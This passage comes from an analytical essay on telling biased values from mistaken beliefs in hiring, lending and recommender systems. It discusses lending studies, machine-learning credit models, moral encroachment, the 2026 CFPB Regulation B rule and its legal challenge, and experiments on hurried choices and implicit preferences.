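However, people do not always agree on how to interpret behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People would probably also disagree about dislike of a group, which some would call an ugly preference and others a kind of irrationality.

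Even if everyone agreed that a stereotype is an error and dislike is not, they could not tell from the recruiter's decisions which one she has.

### Evidence other than choices

The no-free-lunch result still allows the recruiter's goals to be learned by other means. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the record must fail at least half the time in one of them. The paper lists what could distinguish such worlds: reliable statements of preference, interventions, or justified limits on which worlds are possible.

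Asking the recruiter about her beliefs helps only if one assumes that she is honest and knows what she believes, because her answers are also behavior that a complete policy would include. Under that assumption, the stereotype account becomes more plausible if she says that group B averages 50.

One might also try to separate values from errors by looking at how a person reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior. But this would work only if a variable labeled "probability of winning" really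 represented that probability, and human brains have no labeled variables.

In an experiment, researchers change a person's situation and observe how she reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is necessary. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a recruiter uses two agencies whose candidates succeed 60% and 48% of the time, but she mistakes one success in six for a failure, so she sees success rates of 50% and 40%. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of a recruiter who starts with the same expectations, notices every success, and uses agencies whose candidates really do succeed 50% and 40% of the time.

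The same reasoning applies if she overlooks successes only among people from group B. Her choices would then look like accurate statistical discrimination by a recruiter in a world where group B really did worse. Both recruiters want successful hires, so even knowing their goal would not reveal the error. In simulations, several classifiers did no better than chance at detecting this kind of bias from up to 800 choices. An observer who also saw the actual results could detect it, which is a good reason to record how people perform after they are hired.

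Biechy and colleagues show that interventions can reveal confirmation bias, which in their model makes users discount failures of options they already favor. The observer forces an option to fail repeatedly, and an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one keeps choosing it. In their simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. But the test cannot detect the bias of someone who overlooks successes and sees every failure correctly, because she reacts to a forced failure just as an unbiased person would. Biechy and colleagues also think researchers should be strictly prohibited from fabricating outcomes for real people, so an employer could not properly use this test on the recruiter even if it could detect her bias.

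## Lending: whose goal defines an error, and when accurate predictions are refused

A decision-maker's goal is easier to identify when her employer ties her pay to it. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied the loan examiners of a British company that makes small, very expensive loans to people with poor credit. The company wanted to profit from each customer over the long run, but it rewarded its examiners for results in the first few months. Whether the examiners were biased depends on which goal is used to judge them.

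### A bonus based on the first few months

The loans ranged from £200 to £2,000, usually lasted less than six months and carried interest of about 600% a year. After a month, borrowers in good standing could top their loan back up to the original amount, and many took out further loans. Most of the company's profit came from this repeat borrowing. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

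First-time applicants at a branch met an examiner, who checked their credit history, asked about their income and decided on the spot. She could only accept or reject them, because the company set the loan amount, interest rate and repayment schedule. A blind rotation assigned each native-born applicant to any examiner on duty and each immigrant to one from a similar background. Within those pools, chance decided whether an applicant got a strict or a lenient examiner, so Dobbie and his co-authors could study marginal applicants much as researchers had studied marginal defendants in the bail courts. They had 45,507 applications, decided by 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014.

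Examiners earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted within a few months. The company could hardly have based the bonus on long-run results, since 62% of its examiners left within six months.

A bonus like this can produce a group gap even if examiners have no dislike of any group and no false beliefs. In a simplified version of the researchers' model,

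long-run profit required = examiner's threshold ÷ early result per pound of long-run profit

Suppose an examiner predicts every applicant's results correctly and approves anyone whose expected early result is worth at least 100 points towards her bonus. For native-born applicants, each pound of expected long-run profit brings half a point. Immigrants are more likely to miss an early payment after an unexpected bill, so for them each pound brings only a quarter of a point. She will therefore accept native-born applicants who should earn the company at least £200, but immigrants only if they should earn it at least £400.

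### Biased by profit, apparently unbiased by default

The outcome test gives a different result here for each goal. The table shows the estimated differences between marginal applicants, with standard errors in brackets.

| Marginal applicants | Long-run profit | Default on first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants minus native-born | +£570 (173) | −2.5 points (11.4) |
| Older minus younger | +£348 (163) | −14.4 points (10.4) |
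| Women minus men | −£10 (128) | −8.3 points (11.9) |

A marginal immigrant applicant earned the company £767, compared with £197 for a marginal native-born applicant. An examiner who cared about long-run profit would have accepted more immigrants and fewer native-born applicants until these profits were equal. The examiner would also have accepted more older applicants and fewer younger ones. Comparing average rather than marginal borrowers would have shown gaps of only £102 by nationality and £88 by age.

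None of the differences in default is statistically significant. Dobbie and colleagues say this confirms that the examiners were unbiased on the measure that determined their bonuses, but that conclusion seems too strong. Marginal older applicants defaulted less often than marginal younger ones, as one would expect if examiners held older applicants to a stricter standard. The true difference could plausibly range from about 35 points lower to 6 points higher. The estimate for immigrants is close to zero but about as imprecise.

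Better evidence comes from the applicants whom stricter examiners rejected. The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected 8.5 more of every 100 applicants than the most lenient fifth did. The researchers trained one model to predict default and another to predict long-run profit, then asked what would have happened if each model had chosen whom to reject instead of the examiners. The table shows each model's result on the outcome it was trained to predict.

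| Who or what chose the extra rejections | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter examiners | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| A model using all recorded characteristics | −4.8 points | +£38 |
| A model without nationality, age or gender | −3.9 points | +£33 |
| The applicant's credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |

The stricter examiners reduced defaults by about half as much as the best model could have, and by far more than the credit score would have. But they lowered the company's profit, which would have been higher if they had rejected people at random. They were evidently good at spotting early defaults but poor at spotting valuable customers.

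The differences between groups also fit this explanation. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of default, the profit model's estimates were £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. The estimates were about the same for men and women, and the researchers found no bias against women.

Prejudice is a less likely explanation, because immigrants usually met examiners from their own background and the examiners tended to be older. People can be prejudiced against their own group, but claiming that here would require extra support. Stereotyping doesn't fit well either, because immigrants were 2.1 times as likely as native-born applicants to be in the most profitable quarter, and exaggerating that difference should have helped them. Examiners' experience didn't reduce the bias.

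If the bonus is the cause, competition may not remove the bias, because rival lenders also need to pay examiners before long-run results are known. The bias against immigrants was about as large in London, where the company had more competitors, as it was elsewhere.

### Examiner, company and borrower

Whether a rejection is an error depends on whose goal is used to judge it. An examiner who rejects a profitable immigrant applicant may have made no mistake as far as her own pay is concerned. Showing her the profit figures would not correct any belief she holds or give her a reason to change. The rejection is an error from the company's point of view, even though the company's pay scheme rewards it. The company may have been willing to bear the cost if the alternative was a bonus that most examiners would leave too soon to collect.

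A developer who builds a system from the company's records faces the same choice when picking a training target. A model trained on first-loan default would serve the goal in the examiners' contracts more accurately than the examiners do. It could pass an outcome test based on default and still turn away immigrants and older people who would have been good customers. A model trained on long-run profit would accept more of them. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that using it for marginal decisions would raise profit by £163 per applicant, or 61%, and using it for all decisions by £55 per applicant, or 21%. These gains are partly hypothetical. Nobody knows what the people who never borrowed would have paid, so the researchers assumed that the model predicts it perfectly.

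They conclude that the profit model could both increase profit and eliminate bias. But profit here means everything customers paid the company minus everything it lent them, so removing this bias means lending more often to the people who will pay the most beyond what they borrow. The marginal immigrant, for example, paid the company £767 more than she had borrowed, on loans that began at about £300.

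The loans may have helped some of those borrowers, for instance by paying to repair a car they needed for work, and left others worse off. The researchers acknowledge that economists know little about how such loans affect borrowers' welfare, and they don't try to estimate the effect. If the loans do harm, the examiners' strictness protected immigrants, and the applicants with a grievance are the native-born ones the company accepted too readily. A regulator concerned with borrowers would want the model trained to predict a different outcome, perhaps an applicant's finances a year later, which the company had no reason to record.

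The bail judges' goal was easier to determine because New York law specifies the risk they should consider. Few employers or lenders have such a rule, so a finding that their staff make mistakes depends on the goal chosen to judge them, which the staff may not share.

### Better predictions and wider gaps

Even a lender with an agreed goal and fair data can have a gap between groups that correcting errors will not remove. A more accurate model can also widen the gap.

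Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan of £100, and all have the same credit score. People with steady incomes default 5% of the time, and people with irregular incomes default 15% of the time. In group A, 700 applicants have steady incomes, compared with 300 in group B. The lender's old model is too simple to use the income records. It predicts a 10% risk for everybody, which is correct on average. A new model finds the pattern and predicts 5% for people with steady incomes and 15% for the rest. Its average prediction is 8% for group A and 12% for group B, although it has no information about groups and treats people with the same kind of income identically.

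If the lender accepts risks of up to 12%, it used to accept everyone and now accepts 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so most of group B has lost access to credit. If its limit is 8%, it used to accept nobody and now accepts the same 70% and 30%, so nobody has lost access and 300 members of group B have gained a loan. The new gap is 40 percentage points in both cases, so a regulator could not tell from its size alone which of these had happened.

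In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used American mortgage records to compare a traditional statistical model of default with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates according to predicted risk, the switch increased the differences in rates both between and within groups.

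They consider two ways this could happen. A flexible model can find real but complicated relationships between default and ordinary facts such as income, as in the example above. Or it can infer a borrower's race from a combination of permitted facts and use it to predict default, which they call triangulation. They attribute most of the increase to flexibility. If that is right, preventing models from inferring race would leave most of the new gap in place.

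### The case for using an accurate prediction

A lender that uses the new model makes no factual mistake. If the lender stops using it, somebody has to pay for the defaults the lender no longer foresees. Suppose the lender loses the whole £100 when a borrower defaults and wants only to break even. Under the old model it must charge everyone about £11. Under the new one it can charge people with steady incomes about £5 and people with irregular incomes about £18. The old price made borrowers with steady incomes subsidise those with irregular incomes. Those who overpaid included 300 members of group B, who would be better off under the new model even though it widens the gap.

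Using group membership can sometimes help the disadvantaged group, as it could for the job applicants with unenthusiastic references. At the British lender, immigrants and older applicants were more profitable than their risk of default suggested. A lender that wanted profit and could consider nationality and age would have had a reason to accept more of them. Accurate statistical discrimination would have helped them, at least if getting such a loan is a benefit.

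The defense is strongest against someone who thinks all bias consists of mistakes. It shows only that the lender has its facts right, and a lender can do that and still act unfairly.

### Objections to accurate predictions about groups

One objection is that a prediction can be accurate for a group but wrong about an applicant. A member of group B with an excellent record may be refused a loan because of what other people did. But every prediction from past data has this problem. Someone with an irregular income who would have repaid can be refused for the same reason, and few people think lenders should ignore income. The objection therefore depends on showing why race is different. One reason is that people can't change their race. Another is that lenders, employers and landlords may all rely on the same generalization, so that the same people are wrongly refused many times.

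The philosopher Deborah Hellman has a different concern, which she calls compounding injustice. She discusses insurers who charged women more if their partners had beaten them, because such women were more likely to make claims. The prediction was accurate, but the higher price added to the harm the women had already suffered. In the same way, people may have irregular incomes because employers discriminated against them, and then pay more for credit. This objection applies to income as much as to race, so it supports limiting neutral criteria as well as banning the direct use of race. It doesn't settle the hard question of who should bear the cost. Ignoring the risk doesn't help a borrower who then defaults, and it isn't obvious why the lender's other customers should pay for what an employer did.

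Predictions can also help make themselves true, like the hiring beliefs in Arrow's model. Suppose 10% of borrowers in either group default when the monthly payment is £100, and 15% default when it is £120. A lender that thinks group B is riskier charges its members £120, sees 15% of them default, and concludes that it was right. A model trained on its records will make the same prediction, and will be accurate as long as the lender keeps charging those prices. This objection is partly factual, because the lender could test it by offering some members of each group the other price and checking whether both groups default at the same rate when charged the same amount. If they do, the lender was mistaken about why group B defaulted more often, even though it predicted the rate correctly.

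Some philosophers argue that an accurate statistic may not be enough to justify a belief about a person, because the evidence a belief requires depends partly on what is morally at stake. This view is known as moral encroachment. In a standard example, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a woman mistook him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Philosophers who discuss the case usually suppose that most of the Black men in the building worked there, which would make her guess statistically reasonable, but many people still feel that she wronged him.

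In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the evidence seems to support it. Renée Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations* (2020) is about accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. She argues that people need more evidence to accept a claim when an error would be more harmful, and that errors based on race are especially harmful because they fall repeatedly on the same people. Sarah Moss extends the idea to judgments of probability in *Moral Encroachment* (2018). On her account, someone who judges a person by a statistic may have a duty to keep in mind that this person could be an exception, and in that case they don't know what they could otherwise have concluded from the statistic.

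Georgi Gardiner disagrees in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), holding that moral considerations do not change what the evidence supports. She argues that ordinary standards of evidence already condemn most racist beliefs, because the people who hold them have usually exaggerated a statistic or overlooked something about the individual. If the evidence does support a belief, she thinks any wrong must lie outside the believing itself, for example in how the person treats others.

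A bank that assigns an applicant a 12% risk of default does not believe that she will default, so arguments about outright belief don't directly apply to it. Moss's argument does apply, because it covers probabilities, but the bank already allows for exceptions when it estimates 12% rather than 100%. Bolinger's account seems the most useful here, since refusing a loan means acting on the estimate. It suggests that a bank should look for evidence about the applicant herself, such as her rent payments, before it rejects her because of a group average. Gardiner could recommend the same thing because it would improve the prediction. Bolinger and Gardiner would disagree only when no better evidence is available, and the question then is how much the bank should be willing to lose for fairness.

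### What American credit law forbids

Legislators have already answered part of that question. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) note in the working-paper version of *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* that American and British lenders may not discriminate against minorities or women, even on the basis of an accurate prediction. The main American law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to cover sex and marital status and extended in 1976 to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance.

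The Act lets lenders consider age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided the system does not count old age against an applicant, but it gives no similar permission for race. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, since either characteristic could help a model predict default, so Congress evidently thought that using race was worse.

When the Senate committee explained the 1976 changes, it objected to refusing credit because of "characteristics that have nothing to do with his or her creditworthiness" (quoted in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). That describes a mistake, but the ban on using race also applies to a lender who has found that race helps predict repayment. In that case, the ban can only rest on a value.

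Neutral criteria raise a harder problem, because income, postcode and credit history can all produce group gaps even when nobody considers race. From 1977, Regulation B, the federal credit regulation, dealt with such criteria through an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulation, took the idea from Griggs, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. A lender could defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal practice would have met that need about as well.

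This test was aimed mainly at avoidable gaps, so a lender could keep using an accurate neutral predictor that widened a gap if it had no comparable alternative. If an American lender had used a bonus scheme like the British company's, older applicants could have argued that the scheme held them to a higher standard for no good reason. They could have pointed to the profit model as an alternative that would have been better for both them and the lender. The lender could have replied that it needed a bonus its examiners could earn before they left the job.

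### The 2026 credit rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, removed the regulation's effects test in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective from July 21. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) adds a statement that the Act does not provide for one. A lender's use of neutral criteria now violates Regulation B only if the criteria act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic.

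The CFPB argues mainly that the credit law lacks language about the effects of an action, which the Supreme Court has looked for when finding disparate-impact liability in other laws. The employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the housing law covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a listed characteristic. The Federal Reserve Board had relied on congressional committee reports instead of the text, which the CFPB considers insufficient.

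Critics reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in Griggs, and that the 1976 Senate report named Griggs as a guide to applying the credit law. They add that the law makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the punitive damages provision may refer to degrees of intent. Critics also note that Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the law to intentional discrimination and passed neither.

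The biggest problem for the CFPB's textual argument is Inclusive Communities, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court found that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. That holding covers a section on property transactions, including home loans, that has no phrase about effects and resembles the credit law. The CFPB responds that the same section exempts property appraisers, that this exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has nothing similar. Lower-court decisions are of limited help. Two federal appeals courts have found disparate-impact liability in the credit law, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions, and two other appeals courts have assumed such liability without deciding the question.

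The agency says that "policy cannot override the law", but it also gives policy reasons. It fears that lenders trying to avoid disparate-impact claims will adjust their policies with race in mind, which the Act forbids. It thinks this raises constitutional problems. It also expects the effects test to burden developers of AI models that might extend credit to more people. Opponents said during the consultation that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders adjusting their policies in this way.

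The critics' main practical worry is that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when a model makes the decision. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit campaign group, argues that a developer's choice of data can "bake in" earlier discrimination. The CFPB replies that lenders remain liable for using proxies intentionally. That does not cover a developer who trains a model on a biased record without knowing or caring what is in it. Franglen at St George's explicitly penalised applicants for their names, which would still count as direct discrimination. A modern credit model could produce a similar gap from hundreds of neutral facts without anyone intending it.

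The new rule gives legal weight to something close to the distinction between values and errors. A lender who uses race directly still breaks the law, whether the reason is dislike, a true belief or a false belief. But if a lender mistakenly adopts a neutral criterion that predicts nothing and excludes more people from one group, those people have no claim under federal credit law. This is a strange result if errors are the easiest kind of bias to justify correcting. It makes more sense if the law should punish people for what they intend and leave lenders to find their own mistakes, which cost them money, although the British lender is a reason to doubt that they always will.

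The same rule restricts lenders who deliberately try to narrow a gap between groups. The old regulation let for-profit lenders set up special credit programs for groups that would otherwise have trouble getting loans. According to the CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, these lenders' programs may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. A lender may still choose a model with a smaller gap because it is more profitable, but it has less room to help a group at its own expense.

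### What remains, and the lawsuit

The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so people can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans, and some states have similar laws. The rule should therefore have the most effect on credit unrelated to housing, such as car loans and credit cards. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would keep their compliance programs because of these other laws. But BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lenders' models for bias, say they have already lost work as lenders respond to the rule.

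Both companies joined the National Fair Housing Alliance and another non-profit, Rise Economy, in suing the CFPB on May 27, 2026. They argue that the agency misread the Act, ignored evidence and gave the public too little time to comment. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, and adopted it as proposed. A critic quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* says the agency admitted that it often lacked the data to estimate the rule's costs and benefits.

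The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have been operating under it since July 21 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The two sides have until January 12, 2027 to finish filing their written arguments. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks a majority may well agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act.

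## Hurried choices, considered choices and prejudice that people endorse

The 2026 credit rule depends on what a lender intended, but people also treat groups differently without intending to, particularly when they decide in a hurry. Psychologists often contrast fast, automatic thinking with slow, deliberate thinking. Stereotypes and gut feelings work quickly, so a recruiter who skims applications may reject people she would have interviewed after a careful reading. This suggests a test in which her considered choices show what she values, and any gap between groups that appears only in her hurried choices is an error.

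Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, apply similar reasoning to machine learning in general. Developers of a recommender system train it to predict clicks and hope to learn what people want, but people can click mindlessly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, test the idea on prejudice. They use the word "preferences" for considered choices, while accepting that nobody can know for certain what a person truly prefers. Their model, slightly simplified, is

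apparent appeal = appeal on reflection × (1 − b)

for anything that comes from an out-group, meaning people of a different race, gender or religion from the person choosing. The discount b is larger when people choose quickly. A system that learns from quick choices should therefore rank out-group items lower than one that learns from slow choices, even if the same people made both.

### Choosing films against the clock

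In the experiments, people chose four films from 42, and the researchers promised them a link to watch one of the four. Each film came with a real review and an invented recommender ("Amanda A. recommends"), whose name signaled race and gender. As in a correspondence study, the researchers assigned the names at random, so the films each group recommended were equally good on average. Some participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a message that this was plenty.

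Agan and colleagues ran the experiment with 981 people with a racial make-up similar to that of the United States, then with 753 white men. They also trained one recommender system on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices. Both systems then ranked films for the same set of people, whose choices were not in either system's training data.

| Participants | Condition | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the system's ranking |
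|---|---|---|---|
| 981 Americans | Unrushed | 0.9 or 1.4 points | 1.0 places |
| 981 Americans | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | Unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

(The paper's text and its regression results give different figures for the unrushed Americans. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level.)

Rushing widened the gap in people's own choices in the first experiment but not in the second. The average widening across the two, weighted by precision, is about 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.8, which is weaker evidence of an effect than the first experiment alone provides.

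The recommender systems were biased in every condition, even where people showed no detectable bias. For example, people might choose 13% of the films that their own group recommends and 12.5% of the others. Nobody would notice this difference in one person's choices, but a system that ranks films by how likely people are to choose them would put the own-group film first every time two films were otherwise alike. The same thing happened when a system averaged out the recruiter's moods and then applied a cut-off.

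This does not explain why the rushed system was more biased among the white men, who were if anything slightly less biased when rushed. The researchers trained only one system per condition, so part of the difference may come from who happened to be in each training set.

In a third experiment, a new sample of white men all chose in a hurry. Those who saw the films in random order favored their own group by 0.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw them in the order produced by the rushed system from the second experiment favored it by 4.3 points. People tend to start at the top of a list, so a biased ranking leads to more biased choices. A platform may then train its next system on those choices.

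Even if haste widens the gap, hurried participants may not be making a mistake. Agan and colleagues note that tastes in film differ somewhat by race and gender, so a participant could reasonably expect to agree with a recommender like herself. In Aigner and Cain's formula, an employer relies more on the group average when the test is less reliable. Similarly, a participant with 15 minutes can read the reviews, while one in a hurry has little information besides the name. Agan and colleagues reply that if names carried information, unhurried participants would use them too. But unhurried participants would need names less, so we would expect the estimated gaps among them to be small but positive, as they are.

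### Two rankings on Facebook

Agan and colleagues compared two of Facebook's algorithms to see whether the effect might matter outside the laboratory. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know ranks people the user might add as friends. In a survey of 300 users, respondents reported deliberating more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, although the difference was only 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

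The researchers then interviewed 662 American users, who shared their screens. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 posts in their News Feed, and interviewers noted the poster's apparent race. For 436 users, the researchers also collected the first 60 friend suggestions and how familiar each suggested person was.

Users gave almost the same ratings to posts by friends of their own race and of other races. But among posts that users equally wanted to see, News Feed ranked those by own-race friends 1.19 places higher, with a standard error of 0.21. The researchers found no own-race advantage in the friend suggestions and could rule out one larger than 0.19 places.

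A repeat of the audit with 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The estimate for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.84 places, not far below the News Feed figure.

The audit gives good evidence that News Feed favored users' own groups beyond what their ratings would justify. It is much weaker evidence that haste was the cause, because the two algorithms differ in other ways. News Feed ranks posts by people the user has already accepted as friends, while the friend-suggestion algorithm ranks people who are not yet friends. Users may also be closer to friends from their own group and comment on their posts deliberately. The News Feed result held for posts by people outside the family, but users can be close to those people too. The researchers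 asked how much users wanted to see a post, but only how familiar a suggested friend was, so the audit would not have detected it if users wanted a more mixed set of friends than the suggestions offered.

Other evidence suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. In an audit of Twitter, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that the platform's engagement-based ranking showed users more hostile posts about out-groups than a chronological ranking did, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

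Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms could correct for haste by comparing behaviors that involve different amounts of thought. Suppose a user would value an out-group friend's post at 10 on reflection. If her bias b is 0.3 when she pauses over a post and 0.1 when she comments on it, the platform will infer a value of 7 from her pauses and 9 from her comments. Using a survey of how automatic each behavior is, it could extrapolate to fully considered behavior and infer 10. But it would also infer 7 and 9 if she valued the post at 9 and her comments were unbiased. Extrapolating assumes that more thought than she gives to commenting would bring her closer to what she values, and data on pauses and comments cannot confirm that.

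### Preferences that need cover

A choice can also vary with how much it would reveal about the person making it. Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, imagine a hiring manager choosing between a man and a woman, each of whom has either an MBA or a PhD. When their qualifications are the same, he picks the woman. When they differ, he picks the man, whichever degree the man has. His choices form a circle:

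woman with MBA > man with MBA > woman with PhD > man with PhD > woman with MBA

No fixed score for each candidate could produce this pattern. Cunningham and de Quidt say he has an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men. They define an implicit preference as one that influences a decision more when the options also differ in other ways.

They applied the idea to an experiment by the political scientist Christopher DeSante, in which Americans divided up to $1,500 in welfare payments between two invented applicants. Some participants saw a white and a Black applicant, which made race conspicuous. Others saw two applicants of the same race. White applicants' advantage over Black applicants was $71 larger when comparing white pairs with Black pairs than within the mixed pairs. When participants had information about the applicants' work ethic, the difference was $66 and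 only marginally significant. Each participant saw one pair, so these averages do not identify any individual as prejudiced.

An implicit preference could be a value or an error. Cunningham and de Quidt show that three explanations fit the manager's choices. He may prefer men but follow a rule that he must choose the woman when all else is equal. That preference could be a value or an error, depending on whether he believes in the rule or merely obeys it. He may prefer men and not want anyone to know, in which case the preference is a value he hides. Or he may have an unconscious good feeling about male candidates that he considers irrelevant but can discount only when nothing else about the candidates could explain it. In that case, the preference is a mistake by his own standards.

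People can also hide a false belief. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024) paid 240 people to pick whichever of two candidates had done better on a logic task. The candidates had already taken the test, so a dislike of working with women could not affect the choice. Employers saw each candidate's gender and any certificates for good results in general knowledge or a word search. When the candidates were equally qualified, employers chose the man 57% of the time, although the women had not done worse. When each held a different certificate, they chose him 58% of the time. These averages are almost the same, but a comparison of each employer's nine decisions showed that 4 to 8% of employers discriminated against women only when the difference in certificates gave them an excuse. They seem to have held a mistaken stereotype that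 they were reluctant to reveal.

A system trained on such a manager's decisions would mostly learn the preference he hides. Real applicants almost always differ in several ways, so the cases in which he favors women would hardly ever arise.

### Reflection as a test of values

If the manager is hiding a preference, his most careful choices reflect it least. The same doubt applies to the Facebook ratings, since users may have wanted to look fair. Agan and colleagues answer that users did not know the study was about race, that none of the 50 they asked guessed it, and that anyone hiding a racial preference would have had to keep a running tally over 60 posts. The last point is less convincing than the others, because a user could rate each Black friend's post a little generously without keeping a tally.

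People can use extra time to think to find excuses for a biased choice. Barron and colleagues cite research in which evaluators seem to have changed their criteria afterwards to justify such a choice. For example, a manager who prefers male candidates may decide that business training is essential when the man has an MBA, and that research is important when the man has a PhD. He could sincerely believe both explanations. If a developer discarded the manager's quick decisions and kept the ones he had reasons for, the prejudice would remain in the data.

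Quick reactions can be better than considered ones. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses the scene in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a chance to hand over Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has thought about it and believes he ought to turn Jim in, because he accepts the morality he grew up with. Instead he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards blames himself for being weak. A system that treated Huck's considered judgment as his values and his impulse as an error would turn Jim in.

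A more basic objection is that people may have no settled preference for reflection to reveal. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes economists who assume that each person has stable, rational preferences that an analyst can recover by removing psychological errors. Someone may reason without error and still want different things in different circumstances. If so, there is no single answer for the platform to recover by extending its trend.

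The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), based on people's desires about their own desires. He describes an addict who wishes his craving for a drug would not move him to act, and another who is glad that it does. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he endorses. Similarly, two recruiters may both feel more at ease with people from group A, but one wishes this did not affect her decisions and the other thinks it should.

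This test doesn't depend on speed. The unwilling addict may plan for days how to get the drug, and an uneasy recruiter may take an hour over a decision that she still regrets. Frankfurt also describes "wantons", who have no view about which of their desires should move them. Many people may be like this while scrolling through Facebook. Their quick choices would then reveal neither a value nor a desire that they reject.

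Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. The recruiter's wish to be unbiased might come from fear of her boss, and we could also ask whether she wants to have that wish. Frankfurt's test still seems more useful than asking whether a choice was hurried, because it identifies the cases in which a person would welcome a correction. Someone who wants help to stop favoring group A has little reason to complain if a system doesn't copy that preference.

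### A prejudice that survives reflection

The case is harder when a recruiter knows the true averages, takes her time, decides with no one watching, and still wants to hire fewer people from group B. She is content with this preference, and her choice is not a mistake by either test.

Gagnon and Nosenzo's *Discrimination Preferences* (2026) provides some evidence of how common such people are. In the study, 3,537 British adults made more than 60,000 anonymous decisions about which workers should receive bonuses for a job they had already done. Each participant usually chose six workers from a pool of 12 that was split evenly between two groups. Participants knew how much work each group had completed but not who had done it.

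When the groups had done equal work, between 89 and 95% of participants opposed favoring either one, depending on whether the groups differed by ethnicity, gender or LGBTQ+ status. The share who consistently favored a particular group ranged from 2% for men to 6% for non-LGBTQ+ workers. Even when participants could earn more by favoring a group, 75% refused. Preferences about whom to work with may be more common, since 22% of participants said they would like a workplace with a larger share of women and 10% one with a larger share of non-LGBTQ+ people.

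Many more people endorsed accurate statistical discrimination. When one group had done more work on average, between 39 and 58% of people gave that group more bonuses, although they gained nothing by doing so and knew that some of its members had done little. Gagnon and Nosenzo interpret this as a moral wish to reward merit. Between 37 and 50% opposed this kind of discrimination. Correcting beliefs would not resolve the disagreement, because everyone already had the right figures.

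### Which preferences should count

One reason to give people what they value is that it makes their lives go better. Utilitarians, who judge policies by the total welfare they produce, have had trouble explaining why the same reason would not support satisfying a prejudice. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds even the presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority could increase total welfare.

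R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, because no real bigot gains as much as his victims lose. But as Chang points out, the totals also depend on how many people are on each side. If removing ten people lowers the welfare of each by 500 units and raises the welfare of 10,000 others by one unit each, total welfare rises by 5,000 units, even if nobody in the majority feels strongly.

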